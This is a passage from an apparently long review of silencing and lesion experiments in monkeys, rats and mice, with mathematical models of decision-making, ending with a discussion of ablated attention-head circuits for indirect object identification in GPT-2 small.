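V1 is instructive on either account. But an area would count as instructive here whether it passes on a signal from the eyes or compares neighboring parts of the image to work out whether a pattern is present. The three-stage design is good at showing that the mouse uses V1's output, but it was not built to show what V1 does to its input to produce that output.

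### Losing one route and losing both

The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, both help direct saccades, the rapid movements a monkey's eyes make when it looks at something new. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018), a review of lesion and silencing techniques, uses this pair to show how one structure can compensate for the loss of another. Losing either causes a temporary deficit, while losing both causes a lasting one.

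Saccades recover after the loss of either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus alone, but the double lesion shows that this recovery is weak grounds for calling either one permissive. Each structure may well supply the information for a saccade, with the other able to take over, as in the OR wiring of neurons A and B. In a perfect OR, though, losing one neuron makes no difference even at first. The temporary deficit after a single lesion suggests either that the surviving structure needs time to take on more of the work or that the sudden loss disturbs it, as losing Nif disturbs HVC.

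Even the double lesion doesn't prove that the two structures do the same thing. They could choose targets by different computations, which would be degeneracy. Or the brainstem circuits that move the eyes might need a minimum of excitation and be able to adjust to losing one source of it but not two. The size and duration of the deficit won't distinguish between these possibilities. Comparing the saccades a monkey makes soon after each lesion would be a better test, because damage to structures that choose targets by different rules should cause different errors.

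*Recovery of Impaired Songs Following Unilateral But Not Bilateral Lesions* found that damage to the thalamic nucleus Uva on one side of the brain impaired zebra finches' song, which recovered substantially in less than 15 days. Damage on both sides impaired it for at least 35 days. After one-sided damage, the individual syllables recovered completely, but the birds ordered them slightly differently from before. This remaining error is a better clue to what Uva contributes than the recovery is, although it might also reflect a change in the rest of the network.

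Changing the method can reverse an effect. Bell and Bultitude mention that people with permanent damage to the frontal eye field are worse at holding back unwanted eye movements, but that people got better at it when researchers briefly disrupted the same area with magnetic pulses through the skull.

### The parietal cortex and decisions

Many neuroscientists have linked the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, to decision-making. In a typical experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of dots in which some drift in one direction, left or right, and the rest move at random. It then looks at a target on the left or right to report which way it thinks the dots drifted. While the monkey watches, the firing of many LIP neurons tracks the accumulated evidence for one of the choices. Electrically stimulating neurons that represent one target also makes the monkey slightly more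 likely to choose it. From the recordings alone, LIP appears to be where the monkey adds up the evidence.

Katz and colleagues reported in 2016 that silencing LIP with muscimol had no effect on monkeys' choices, though it should have impaired them if the decision depended on LIP. A later study by another group found only small biases. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, suspected that the earlier injections had missed many of the relevant neurons and that the rest of the brain had quickly compensated. They mapped each monkey's LIP beforehand, silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, and followed the monkeys' choices trial by trial.

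Two of the four monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of two flashed targets had appeared first. LIP was silenced on one side of the brain, with muscimol in three monkeys and with an engineered receptor and a drug that activates it in the fourth. In the first 100 trials, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, the monkeys at first got only about 60% of trials right when that target was correct, compared with 80 to 100% when the other target was correct.

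In most sessions the bias had almost disappeared by the 500th trial. The three monkeys given muscimol also started later sessions with a weaker bias. The fourth monkey did not, perhaps because its drug dose varied between sessions. Recordings confirmed that the silenced neurons had not recovered. Outside the task, two of the monkeys still ignored treats on the affected side at the end of a session, so the compensation was specific to the decisions they had been practicing.

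Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". Incomplete silencing and quick compensation are a reasonable explanation of the earlier null result, though not the only one. Jeurissen and colleagues also suggest that the dots in the experiment by Katz and colleagues were conspicuous enough for a monkey to decide without adding up evidence over time. If so, there would be little reason to expect the decision to depend on LIP.

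The two results reveal less about what LIP computes than the dispute might suggest. The null result is consistent with LIP receiving a copy of a decision made elsewhere, but also with LIP adding up evidence alongside several other areas, any of which can compensate for its loss. The deficit found by Jeurissen and colleagues makes it hard to maintain that LIP only receives a copy. But the deficit was mainly a bias, and the monkeys' sensitivity to the evidence changed inconsistently across animals. Jeurissen and colleagues compare the effect to making one answer less likely or less valuable.

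One would expect a bias if the silenced neurons had been adding up evidence for one of the two choices, since the LIP on the other side was still working. One would also expect a bias if they had been marking how much the target on that side mattered. Two details favor this second idea. The monkeys that judged flashed targets had the larger bias, and in their task one of the targets fell in the affected half of the visual field, whereas the moving dots always appeared in the other half. LIP also seems to matter for choices that involve no evidence. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* silenced it in two monkeys that were free to choose either of two equally rewarded targets, and concludes that its role depends largely on whether the animal chooses with its eyes or its hand. LIP might still add up evidence when there is some, but a bias alone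 can't show that it does.

The compensation also has more than one possible explanation. Another area may have begun supplying the missing evidence, or the monkeys may have noticed that favoring one side was losing them rewards and started choosing the other side more often. The second explanation would cancel the bias without any change in how the brain handles the evidence, and it would explain why the monkeys went on ignoring treats. Slonina and colleagues warn that rewarding correct answers on silenced trials can teach an animal a new strategy. Never rewarding those trials, or rewarding them at random, makes this less likely, but an animal that can tell when the silencing is on may still start behaving differently on those trials.

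### Better timing and better controls

A defender of silencing can reply that most of these problems have technical solutions. Light can silence neurons too briefly for an animal to relearn anything, in a fraction of a second. Recordings can show whether the target is really silent and whether its neighbors have changed. Quintana and colleagues think that their three stages will make results much easier to interpret, and that nearly any laboratory already silencing neurons with light could adopt them.

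The reply is right about involvement. Jeurissen and colleagues found a deficit where an earlier experiment had found none, because they mapped the area and looked at the first 100 trials. The injections above Nif ruled out a leak into HVC. Silencing can also help interpret recordings. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, researchers measured how well electrical activity in monkeys' visual cortex predicted the monkeys' choices, then silenced the local neurons and measured it again. A signal that predicts the choice just as well when those neurons are silenced probably isn't acting through them.

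Faster silencing doesn't help with the problem that Otchy and colleagues found, and may make it worse. HVC failed because its input from Nif vanished suddenly, and a laser makes input vanish more suddenly than any drug. The failure was a real consequence of silencing Nif, not an experimental error that a better control would have removed. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015), Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, said of using a sharp tool, "The sharper it is, the more careful you have to be." Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) later reviewed the assumptions behind such experiments in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*. They value these methods for informing models of how the brain works, but warn that the results are hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network.

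Even a flawless experiment would leave LIP's role open, because a bias against one target is consistent with both ideas about it. Changing the task, as in the click experiments, can narrow down what an area does even if the silencing is no better. Slonina and colleagues describe experiments in which animals had to tell rising tones from falling ones. Losing the auditory cortex impaired the animals severely when both kinds of tone swept through exactly the same frequencies. The impairment was mild when the frequencies overlapped only in part, because an animal could succeed by listening for the first or last frequency alone. The comparison suggests that the auditory cortex helps to combine frequencies over time, which neither task alone would have shown.

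Precisely timed silencing also helps to test rival accounts, as it did with the counter and the follower. If LIP holds a running total of the evidence, silencing it briefly halfway through the moving dots should erase some of the evidence gathered so far, so early motion should influence the choice less than late motion. If LIP only marks how much each target matters, the same silencing might make the monkey avoid one side, but early and late motion should keep their usual weights. To tell these outcomes apart, an experimenter has to estimate how much each moment of motion contributed to the choice, which requires a mathematical model of the decision.

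## Silencing experiments that test a mathematical model of behavior

A mathematical model of a decision can give each operation its own adjustable number, called a parameter. In a model of the click task, one parameter might set how fast old clicks fade from memory, and another how often the animal guesses. Researchers first fit the model to an animal's normal choices by finding the parameter values that make those choices most probable. They then silence a brain area and test which parameters have to change for the model to reproduce the new choices. If a faster-fading memory reproduces the deficit and more guessing does not, that is evidence that silencing disturbed the animal's memory of the clicks.

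### A model with nine parameters

Bingni Brunton, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody published a model of this kind in 2013, in *Rats and Humans Can Optimally Accumulate Evidence for Decision-Making*. Later silencing experiments used a version of their task in which a rat holds its nose in a central port while speakers on its left and right play clicks at random times, about 40 a second in total, for up to a second. The rat then pokes its nose into a port on one side and gets a reward if that side played more clicks.

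The model keeps a running total, *a*, which rises with each click on the right and falls with each click on the left. Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, give the equation, which in slightly rearranged form is:

da = λa dt + σ_a dW + C(η_R δ_R − η_L δ_L) dt, as long as |a| < B

Here da is the change in the total during a very short time dt. The terms δ_R and δ_L are zero except at the instant of a click on the right or left, when the total jumps by C times η. The nine parameters control the following:

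- Leak (λ). When λ is negative, the total drifts back toward zero and old clicks fade. When λ is positive, the total drifts away from zero and early clicks count for more. The memory is perfect when λ is zero, and otherwise its time constant is 1/λ.
- Noise. Three parameters add randomness to the starting total, to the stored total (σ_a dW) and to the effect of each click (η, which varies around 1).
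- Bound (B). Once the total reaches B in either direction it stops changing, as if the rat had made up its mind.
- Adaptation. Two parameters let one click weaken or strengthen the effect, C, of the clicks that follow it.
- Bias. The rat goes right if the final total is above some boundary, which need not be exactly zero.
- Lapses. On some share of trials the rat ignores the clicks and guesses.

Different parameter settings produce different decision rules. With a bound smaller than one click, the first click determines the choice. With a strong leak, only the last few clicks matter, and with no leak, noise, bound, adaptation, bias or lapses, the model counts perfectly. Erlich and colleagues fitted the model to 47,580 normal trials from 14 rats and found a λ of about 1.2 per second, which gives a time constant of 0.8 seconds, and lapses on about 10% of trials. The rats therefore used clicks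 from the whole sound, with somewhat more weight on the early ones.

### What different kinds of damage would do

If silencing completely removed the running total, the rat would have to guess, no matter how long the sound lasted or how uneven it was between the two sides.

If silencing only shortened the memory, it would reduce the influence of early clicks more than that of late ones. Ignoring the bound and adaptation, a click t seconds before the end of the sound has e^(λt) times the influence of a click at the very end. For a normal rat with a λ of 1.2, a click half a second before the end counts about 1.8 times as much as the last one. If silencing changed λ to −4, the same click would count only 14% as much as the last one. The rat's performance would hardly suffer on sounds shorter than a quarter of a second, but the rat would gain little from longer ones. More frequent lapses would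 instead reduce the influence of early and late clicks in the same proportion.

Silencing one side of the brain may also bias the choice, and the bias can arise before or after the rat settles on a side. The table compares these two cases for an invented rat that guesses on a fifth of trials, and shows how often it would choose the side opposite the silenced area. In the first case, silencing moves the rat's running total toward the silenced side by a fixed amount (one and a half times the spread of the noise). In the second, the rat adds up the clicks and decides as usual, but half of its decisions to go to the opposite side then turn into choices of the silenced side.

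| | Clicks strongly favor the silenced side | Clicks are even | Clicks strongly favor the opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before silencing | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Running total shifted | 10% | 15% | 85% |
| Half of decisions reversed | 5% | 25% | 45% |

A shift in the total impairs performance most when the clicks on the two sides are nearly equal, because strong evidence can outweigh it. Reversing decisions impairs performance proportionally as much on the easiest trials as on the hardest. An experimenter who included only difficult trials could easily confuse the two effects.

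### Silencing the frontal and parietal cortex of rats

Erlich and colleagues used the model to study the frontal orienting fields (FOF), which help to plan turning movements, and the posterior parietal cortex (PPC). Neurons in both areas fire faster as evidence builds up. The team injected muscimol into one or both areas before sessions of the click task.

Accuracy fell by about 10% after injections into the FOF on both sides in four rats. The rats had no trouble on interleaved trials in which they only had to go to a lit port, so they could still move normally. Either more lapses or a leakier memory could explain the deficit on a plot of choices against the difference in clicks. Fitting the model using the times of the individual clicks separated the two explanations. The best fit had a λ of about −4.1, which corresponds to a memory lasting only a quarter of a second, and the lapse rate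 hardly changed. Two simpler checks agreed with the model: the rats did worse mainly on long sounds, and late clicks influenced them more than early ones.

The exact length of the shortened memory is much less certain. Resampling the trials gave values of λ from −7.9 to −1.3. When Erlich and colleagues held the other eight parameters at their normal values, the best λ was −12.4, which would mean a memory of about 0.08 seconds. The normal value of 1.2 came from all 14 rats together, but one of the four rats in this experiment had a λ of −2.7 even without silencing. The greater deficit on long sounds is therefore better evidence for a leakier memory than any single value of λ.

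This result could mean that the FOF stores the running total, but Erlich and colleagues point out that it would also appear if the FOF only carried the total from somewhere else to the movement system. Decisions based on the last quarter of a second might reach the movement system by another route, perhaps directly from the auditory cortex to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Silencing the FOF would leave the rat with this short-memory route, and the change would appear as a leak in a model with only one running total.

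Injections on one side helped to decide between these readings. They made the rats strongly favor the silenced side, and performance fell to chance even on the easiest trials for the other side. Erlich and colleagues let one parameter change at a time and compared four explanations:

| What silencing changes | Log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Decisions reversed after the rat reaches them | −1,963 |
| Clicks on one side count for less | −2,013 |
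| Running total shifted | −2,217 |
| Clicks on one side become noisier | −2,273 |

The log likelihood measures how probable the rats' choices are under each explanation, and values closer to zero are better. The first explanation's log likelihood is 50 higher than the second's, so the choices are about e^50 times as probable under the first. In the best fit, the rats reversed 52% of their decisions to go to the side opposite the silenced FOF. Erlich and colleagues also added extremely easy trials, with 100 clicks a second from one speaker and none from the other, and the bias was about the same size on these too. They concluded that the FOF acts after the running total, between the decision and the movement.

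By contrast, silencing the PPC on one side produced a bias of about 4%, too small to distinguish from chance, and silencing it on both sides reduced accuracy by 3.6%. Erlich and colleagues had good evidence that the drug was working, because silencing the PPC on one side shifted the rats' choices toward that side by 26% on trials with no clicks, when either port gave a reward. It also biased choices in the click task by 15% if the FOF was already silent on both sides. The PPC thus seems to have a weak influence that the FOF normally overrides. However, a brief initial deficit could have gone unnoticed, because each session's results averaged many trials and the monkeys with a silenced LIP recovered within a few hundred trials.

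### When the frontal cortex matters

Hanks, Kopec and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct relationships of parietal and prefrontal cortices to evidence accumulation*, tested the same idea with recordings and brief pulses of light. Averaged over trials, firing in the PPC and the FOF looked similar, ramping up faster in both areas when the evidence was stronger. The researchers then used the model to estimate the running total of evidence at each moment of each trial, and plotted firing against this estimate. In the PPC, firing rose gradually with the total. In the FOF, it changed nearly three times as steeply around zero, so the neurons mostly indicated which side was ahead and not by how much.

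Silencing the FOF should affect choices throughout the sound if the FOF helps to add up the clicks, but only at the end if it just turns the total into a choice. Hanks and colleagues silenced the FOF on one side for half a second at a time. Silencing during the second half of a one-second sound biased choices by 10.6%, about as much as silencing for the whole trial. Silencing during the first half, before the sound, or during the movement had no significant effect. In other rats, they silenced the FOF for only a quarter of a second, and again silencing affected choices only during the last part of the sound.

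This timing is hard to reconcile with the FOF being the only place where the rat keeps its running total, because silencing would then have disrupted the total whenever it came. It is weaker evidence against a total shared between the hemispheres. If the other hemisphere could restore the lost activity once the light went off, early silencing would also not affect the choice. Briefly silencing both sides would test that possibility better.

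Later recordings also suggest that the FOF's signal is not purely categorical. *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields* (Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues, 2022) used a task in which the evidence could switch sides partway through a trial. It reports that the FOF represents evidence throughout the decision, and that this signal grows stronger until the time when the rat may have to act. Early silencing might do little because the signal, though present, is still weak.

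In *Rat Prefrontal Cortex Inactivations during Decision Making*, Piet, Erlich and colleagues (2017) used a small network model to investigate how neurons could cause half of the rat's decisions to reverse. The model is an attractor network, meaning that its activity settles into particular stable states, and it has two nodes, one for each choice. Depending on the strengths of its connections, it can add up evidence, sort a total into one of two categories, or remember a decision already made. Of these three settings, only the memory setting explained why the bias did not depend on the clicks.

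A ball rolling in a landscape illustrates why the settings differ. An integrator is like a flat valley floor where each click nudges the ball left or right. Silencing one node tilts the floor, but enough clicks in one direction can still push the ball uphill. The memory setting is like a landscape with two hollows. Once the ball settles in one of them, the number of clicks it took to get there no longer matters. If silencing makes one hollow shallower, noise will sometimes shake the ball out of it, equally often after easy and difficult trials.

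Piet and colleagues therefore give a possible mechanism for the reversals that Erlich and colleagues had inferred. But comparing settings of one network can't show that the FOF works as this network does. The same bias would arise if each side had a chain of neurons that held the decision for a few hundred milliseconds, and one side's chain failed half the time.

### Predicting the effect of silencing from recordings

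In all these cases, the researchers fitted the model to the deficit after seeing it. A harder test is to fit the model to normal behavior and brain activity, then predict what silencing will do.

Experiments on vision in mice show why a mathematical model of behavior would be useful. In *Distinct roles of visual, parietal, and frontal motor cortices* (2016), Goard, Pho and colleagues trained mice to watch a striped pattern, wait, and then lick or hold back depending on the pattern's orientation. Silencing the visual, parietal or frontal motor cortex while the pattern was on the screen impaired their performance. During the wait, only silencing the frontal motor cortex did. The results from the wait distinguish the frontal motor cortex from the other two areas, but the results from when the pattern was visible show only that the mice needed all three.

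In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) used a task that allowed more kinds of error. Mice saw patterns on a left and a right screen and turned a wheel to bring the one with higher contrast to the middle. If neither screen showed a pattern, they had to hold the wheel still. A mouse could therefore turn the wrong way or fail to turn when there was a pattern.

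The researchers first imaged activity across the top of the cortex, then used a laser to silence one of 52 sites at a time, each on about 1.4% of trials. Only silencing the visual cortex or a frontal area called MOs clearly biased the mice's choices, in both cases away from patterns on the side opposite the silenced site. The size of the bias at each site was proportional to how well activity there had indicated whether a pattern was present on that side. Since the bias appeared in only two regions, this relationship probably depends mostly on the difference between them and the rest of the cortex. Activity in the primary motor cortex strongly predicted whether a mouse would move, but silencing it only slowed the wheel a little and did not make the mice move less often.

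Zatka-Haas and colleagues then built a model that calculates the evidence for each choice from the activity of the visual cortex (V) and MOs (M) on the left and right sides of the brain. For a choice of the right-hand pattern, the evidence is

Z_R = α_R + v_c V_L + v_i V_R + m_c M_L + m_i M_R

and the formula for Z_L is its mirror image. The subscript c marks the weight of the area on the side of the brain opposite the pattern, i marks the weight of the area on the same side, and α is a constant. The probability of choosing right, divided by the probability of not moving, is e^(Z_R), and the same goes for left.

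They estimated the weights from normal sessions. Activity in the visual cortex turned out to count for the pattern on the opposite side and against the one on the same side (v_i was negative). Activity in MOs counted for both, though more for the opposite side. To predict the effect of silencing an area, they set its activity in the model to zero. Some invented numbers for a pattern on the right show why the two areas should then produce different errors:

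| Left side of the brain | Z_R | Z_L | Correct | Wrong way | No movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing silenced | 2.1 | −1.0 | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Visual cortex silenced | 0 | −0.7 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| MOs silenced | 0 | −2.5 | 48% | 4% | 48% |

Silencing the left visual cortex removes evidence for turning toward the right-hand pattern and against turning toward the left-hand one, so the mouse turns the wrong way more often. Silencing the left MOs reduces the evidence for both turns, so the mouse more often fails to move. The real model likewise predicted more wrong turns after visual silencing but not after MOs silencing.

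Zatka-Haas and colleagues tested this with a further silencing experiment and report that the proportions of correct choices, wrong turns and misses "resembled" the predictions. This is impressive, because they had not used the silencing data to set the weights, and the model could have predicted the wrong kind of error. The result supports the predicted pattern of errors more strongly than their predicted size. The prediction did depend partly on silencing, however. The researchers had included only the visual cortex and MOs because silencing showed that those two areas mattered, and had chosen the time windows for their activity partly for the same reason. The experiment was therefore a good test of how the two areas contribute, but a weaker test of whether the model includes the right areas.

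The model also does not explain how the final choice is made. It assumes that an unspecified circuit elsewhere receives the evidence and selects an action at random according to the probabilities.

### Inferring a circuit and perturbing it

Zatka-Haas and colleagues decided in advance how the parts of their model would connect. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, developed a way to infer the connections from recordings. They assume that the activity of many neurons, y, reflects a much smaller circuit, x, whose nodes influence one another:

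y = Qx

dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)

z = w_out x

The matrix Q specifies how strongly each node appears in each neuron. The inputs u reach the nodes through w_in, the nodes act on one another through w_rec, and w_out turns their activity into the behavior, z. The function f replaces negative values with zero. A computer searches for the matrices that best reproduce both the recorded activity and the behavior.

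Langdon and Engel first tried this on artificial networks of 50 units, where they could check the answer. The networks received a stimulus with a color and a direction of motion, and a cue indicating which of the two to judge. A circuit with eight nodes (two each for the cue, color, motion and choice) accounted for 96% of the variation in one network's activity. In this circuit, each cue inhibited the nodes for the feature to be ignored.

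They didn't accept the circuit just because it fitted well. It predicted that weakening the inhibition from the motion cue to the color nodes would let color influence judgments of motion. Weakening the connection from the red node to the "right" node should make right choices rarer when the network judges color. Each of these changes to the small circuit corresponds to a particular pattern of small changes spread over the large network's connections, given by

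change in the large network ∝ q_i q_jᵀ

where q_i and q_j are the columns of Q for the nodes at the receiving and sending ends of the connection. When they applied these patterns to the large network, its behavior changed in the way the small circuit had predicted. Simply silencing some of its units would not have been the same test, because each unit takes part in several nodes.

Langdon and Engel also trained 200 networks on the task. Repeated fits to any one network gave nearly the same circuit, but the circuits of different networks fell into three groups. All three suppressed the irrelevant feature but differed in how evenly they treated the alternatives. Real animals may differ too. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* reports that three rats needed the FOF to perform a flexible decision-making task accurately. We can't tell from that result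 alone whether the rats shared one solution or each had its own.

In a weaker test of the method on real brains, Langdon and Engel applied it to earlier recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing the color and motion task. They again found suppression of the irrelevant feature. When they removed the connections between the nodes from the model, they found much less suppression in the same recordings, so the conclusion depends partly on the kind of model they fitted. They couldn't perturb the monkeys' neurons after the fact, so they looked at the monkeys' mistakes instead. Suppression was weaker on trials when the monkey chose wrongly, as the model with connections predicts. This supports the model, but another factor, such as poor attention, might cause both the weak suppression and the mistakes.

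In the artificial networks, the researchers could test directly which kind of representation affected choices. A standard decoder, which finds the pattern of activity that best predicts the motion, also detected a strong motion signal when the network was supposed to ignore motion. Pushing activity along the pattern for the motion nodes changed the network's choices, while pushing it along the decoder's pattern barely changed them. Doing this in an animal would require controlling many neurons at once, each by a different amount, which ordinary silencing can't do.

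### When several models fit

A fitted model only beats the alternatives that somebody thought to compare with it. The accumulator equation has a single running total, but the rat, like the counter, could instead keep a tally for each side. If the two tallies, R and L, leak at the same rate, then, leaving out noise and the bound,

dR = λR dt + clicks on the right

dL = λL dt + clicks on the left

d(R − L) = λ(R − L) dt + clicks on the right − clicks on the left

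The difference between the tallies obeys the same equation as a single total, so experimenters can't use the choices to distinguish the two algorithms, even with a leak. They could do so by silencing one tally, but they would first have to find the neurons that hold it.

Researchers can at least check that their method can recover the change they report. *Control of adaptive action selection by secondary motor cortex* describes mice that sorted visual stimuli into categories that sometimes switched. Silencing the secondary motor cortex lowered the weight the mice gave to earlier stimuli, but only during the switching period. The researchers simulated choices from the fitted model, fitted the model to those choices, and recovered the lower weight. This makes it less likely that the fitting procedure produced the result, but a different model might still describe the mice better. Predicting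 the result of a new task or a new kind of silencing, as Zatka-Haas and colleagues did, is a stronger test because rival models can make different predictions.

### Parameters and brain regions

Even when only one parameter changes, the silenced region need not be where the brain carries out the operation that parameter describes. Silencing the FOF on both sides, for example, changed the leak, although the FOF probably doesn't store the running total. Silencing the same region can also change different parameters in different tasks. In *The rat frontal orienting field dynamically encodes value for economic decisions*, Bao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) silenced the FOF while rats chose between a lottery and a small but certain reward, and the rats chose the lottery less often. A change in ρ best explained this in their model, where the formula U = V^ρ converts the size of a reward, V, into its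 worth to the rat, U. This result gives no reason to expect that silencing the FOF also reverses decisions about clicks. The FOF may do one thing that plays a different part in each task, or it may do several things.

An operation also does not have to take place in a single region. *Causal contribution and dynamical encoding in the striatum during evidence accumulation* reports that rats also need part of the striatum to do the click task well. *Neural Population Dynamics Underlying Evidence Accumulation in Multiple Rat Brain Regions (2021)* fitted one model to both choices and neural firing, and found clearly different patterns of accumulation in the PPC, the FOF and the striatum. *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* found that, in mice judging which side had more visual cues, silencing different cortical areas affected the use of evidence over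 different stretches of time. A model with one λ can describe the whole animal well while combining several memories of different lengths.

Silencing several areas in the same task, as this mouse study did, can reveal such differences. Recording from an area as well as silencing it shows whether it carries the quantity in the model. Changing the task can reveal whether the area supplies the same quantity under other conditions. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* found that silencing MOs made mice less likely to stick with their earlier choices, whereas an older study found that lesions in this area made rats in a maze more likely to do so. The researchers suggest that MOs may carry the same signal about past choices in both tasks, and that the maze, which rewarded alternating, led the rats' brains to use it in reverse. Recording from MOs in the same animals during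 both kinds of task would be one way to test this.

### Silencing beyond the model's range

A model fitted to a healthy animal describes a brain whose parts are all working, so setting one area's activity to zero in the model assumes that the rest of the brain still treats its inputs as before. This assumption failed in the finches that lost their song when Nif was silenced, because the sudden loss of input disrupted HVC. In a more extreme case, rats stopped doing the task altogether when Erlich and colleagues first silenced the FOF on both sides with 300 nanograms of muscimol per side. None of the model's nine parameters describes this, and the researchers had to reduce the dose to a quarter of that to get choices they could fit. They also warn that silencing one side may unbalance the two hemispheres so strongly that the resulting bias hides a smaller role for the FOF in adding up clicks.

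Partial silencing at several strengths can show whether the model still applies. If the model describes the FOF's contribution correctly, a larger dose should reverse a larger share of decisions without changing how the rat weighs early and late clicks. The overall bias grew with the dose in the FOF but not in the PPC. Recording from connected areas during silencing would show whether they still respond normally to the clicks, and comparing the first silenced trials with later ones would show whether the rat is adapting. If the parameters drift over the session while the target stays equally silent, the experimenter can't use one set of values to describe what the area did before silencing.

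## Ablated circuits in language models and doubts about what they explain

Researchers who silence part of a language model can see everything that happens in the rest of it, whereas those who silence part of a rat's brain see only a little of how the rest responds. If finding the necessary parts is ever enough to explain a computation, it should be enough in a language model. The best-known attempt to explain one this way concerns a small task in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

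### Finding the other name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They measured performance by subtracting the model's score for the other name from its score for the right one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

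A simple algorithm solves the task: find all the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues searched for the attention heads that might carry this out by working backward from the output. They looked for heads that directly affect the final scores, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. To do this they used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different sentence, but only along chosen connections. The replacement came from a sentence with the same grammar and three unrelated names, so it contained no information about which name appears twice.

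The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups.

| Heads | Proposed role | Effect of patching | What the heads attend to or write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Copy the remaining name to the output | Score difference falls | Attend mostly to "Mary" and write the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | Lower the scores of names | Score difference rises | Attend to names and write the opposite |
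| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Steer the name movers away from "John" | Name movers attend more to "John", and the difference falls | Attend to the second "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | Signal that "John" has appeared before | Score difference falls | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | Give the same signal by another route | Score difference falls | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
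| Previous token heads | Mark the word after the first "John" for the induction heads | Score difference falls | Attend to the preceding word |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name when the name movers are missing | Large direct effect once the name movers are gone | Varied |

Wang and colleagues assigned most of the heads' roles by reading attention patterns and outputs. Patching showed that the answer depends on three name movers, but not that they copy names. To test for copying, they used each head's weights, without ablation, to calculate what it would write if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

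Attention patterns are weaker evidence, because a head can attend to a word without copying anything useful from it. The evidence for the role of the duplicate token heads is largely their attention patterns, both in these sentences and in strings of random tokens. Wang and colleagues list further checks they had no time to do, such as testing whether these heads copy information about position.

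One set of patching experiments did test a role. The S-inhibition heads might signal to the name movers which name to avoid or which position in the sentence to avoid, and the experiments were informative because these two accounts predicted different results. The researchers replaced the signals that reach the S-inhibition heads from the duplicate token and induction heads with signals from other sentences. When the repeated name first appeared in a different position in those sentences, the drop in the score difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the names were different but the positions were the same, it was less than 8% as large. The heads earlier in the circuit therefore mostly pass on a position rather than a name.

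Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) combined the same kinds of evidence in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, a study of syllogisms. GPT-2 medium had to complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C and not B. They report a "sufficient and necessary" circuit, meaning that ablating its heads impairs performance and keeping only those heads preserves it. But to explain the circuit by saying that one head suppresses B, they had to examine that head's output. When the head attends to a letter, it lowers that letter's score.

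### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let F(C) be the average score difference when every head outside the circuit C is fixed at its average output. M is the whole model, K is a set of heads that the researcher also removes, v is a single head, and C \ K is C without the heads in K.

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

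minimality score of v = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the full model. It is complete if the circuit and the model still perform about equally well no matter which of the circuit's heads researchers remove from both. It is minimal if removing any one of its heads changes its performance, though for some heads this may happen only after certain other heads have been removed.

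Researchers test completeness because models can contain redundant circuits. Suppose a model has two identical copies of a circuit, and either can do the task alone. A researcher who finds only one copy has a faithful circuit. But when they remove that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still works using the other copy.

The 26 heads achieved 87% of the model's score difference, leaving a faithfulness gap of 0.46. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer, with a gap of 0.1, although it left out heads that the model uses. The 26 heads did well on completeness when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, they found some with an incompleteness of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's score difference. Every head passed the minimality test,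 though some changed the difference by only about 1%.

None of these three tests depends on the heads' proposed roles, so swapping the labels "duplicate token head" and "S-inhibition head" would not change the results. The circuit is also only part of the mechanism, because the researchers left every MLP block in place. The model could still do the task after losing any single MLP block other than the first, but not after losing all the later blocks together.

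A different experiment did test the proposed algorithm. If the model discards names that appear twice, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tried passages about John and Mary with an extra sentence, "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives away a bottle of milk. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. The result also shows that the algorithm is incomplete. It would discard both names and output neither, but the model still rated the right name as more likely 77% of the time.

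### When other heads take over

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name movers together, but the score difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, now had a strong direct effect on the output. Only four of them already behaved much like name movers before the ablation. Of the others, two attended equally to both names, one favored the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

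An experimenter who only ablated the name movers and measured the output would have concluded that they were unnecessary, but path patching showed that they normally produce much of the answer. This resembles the OR wiring of neurons A and B, except that the backup heads contribute more when the name movers are missing.

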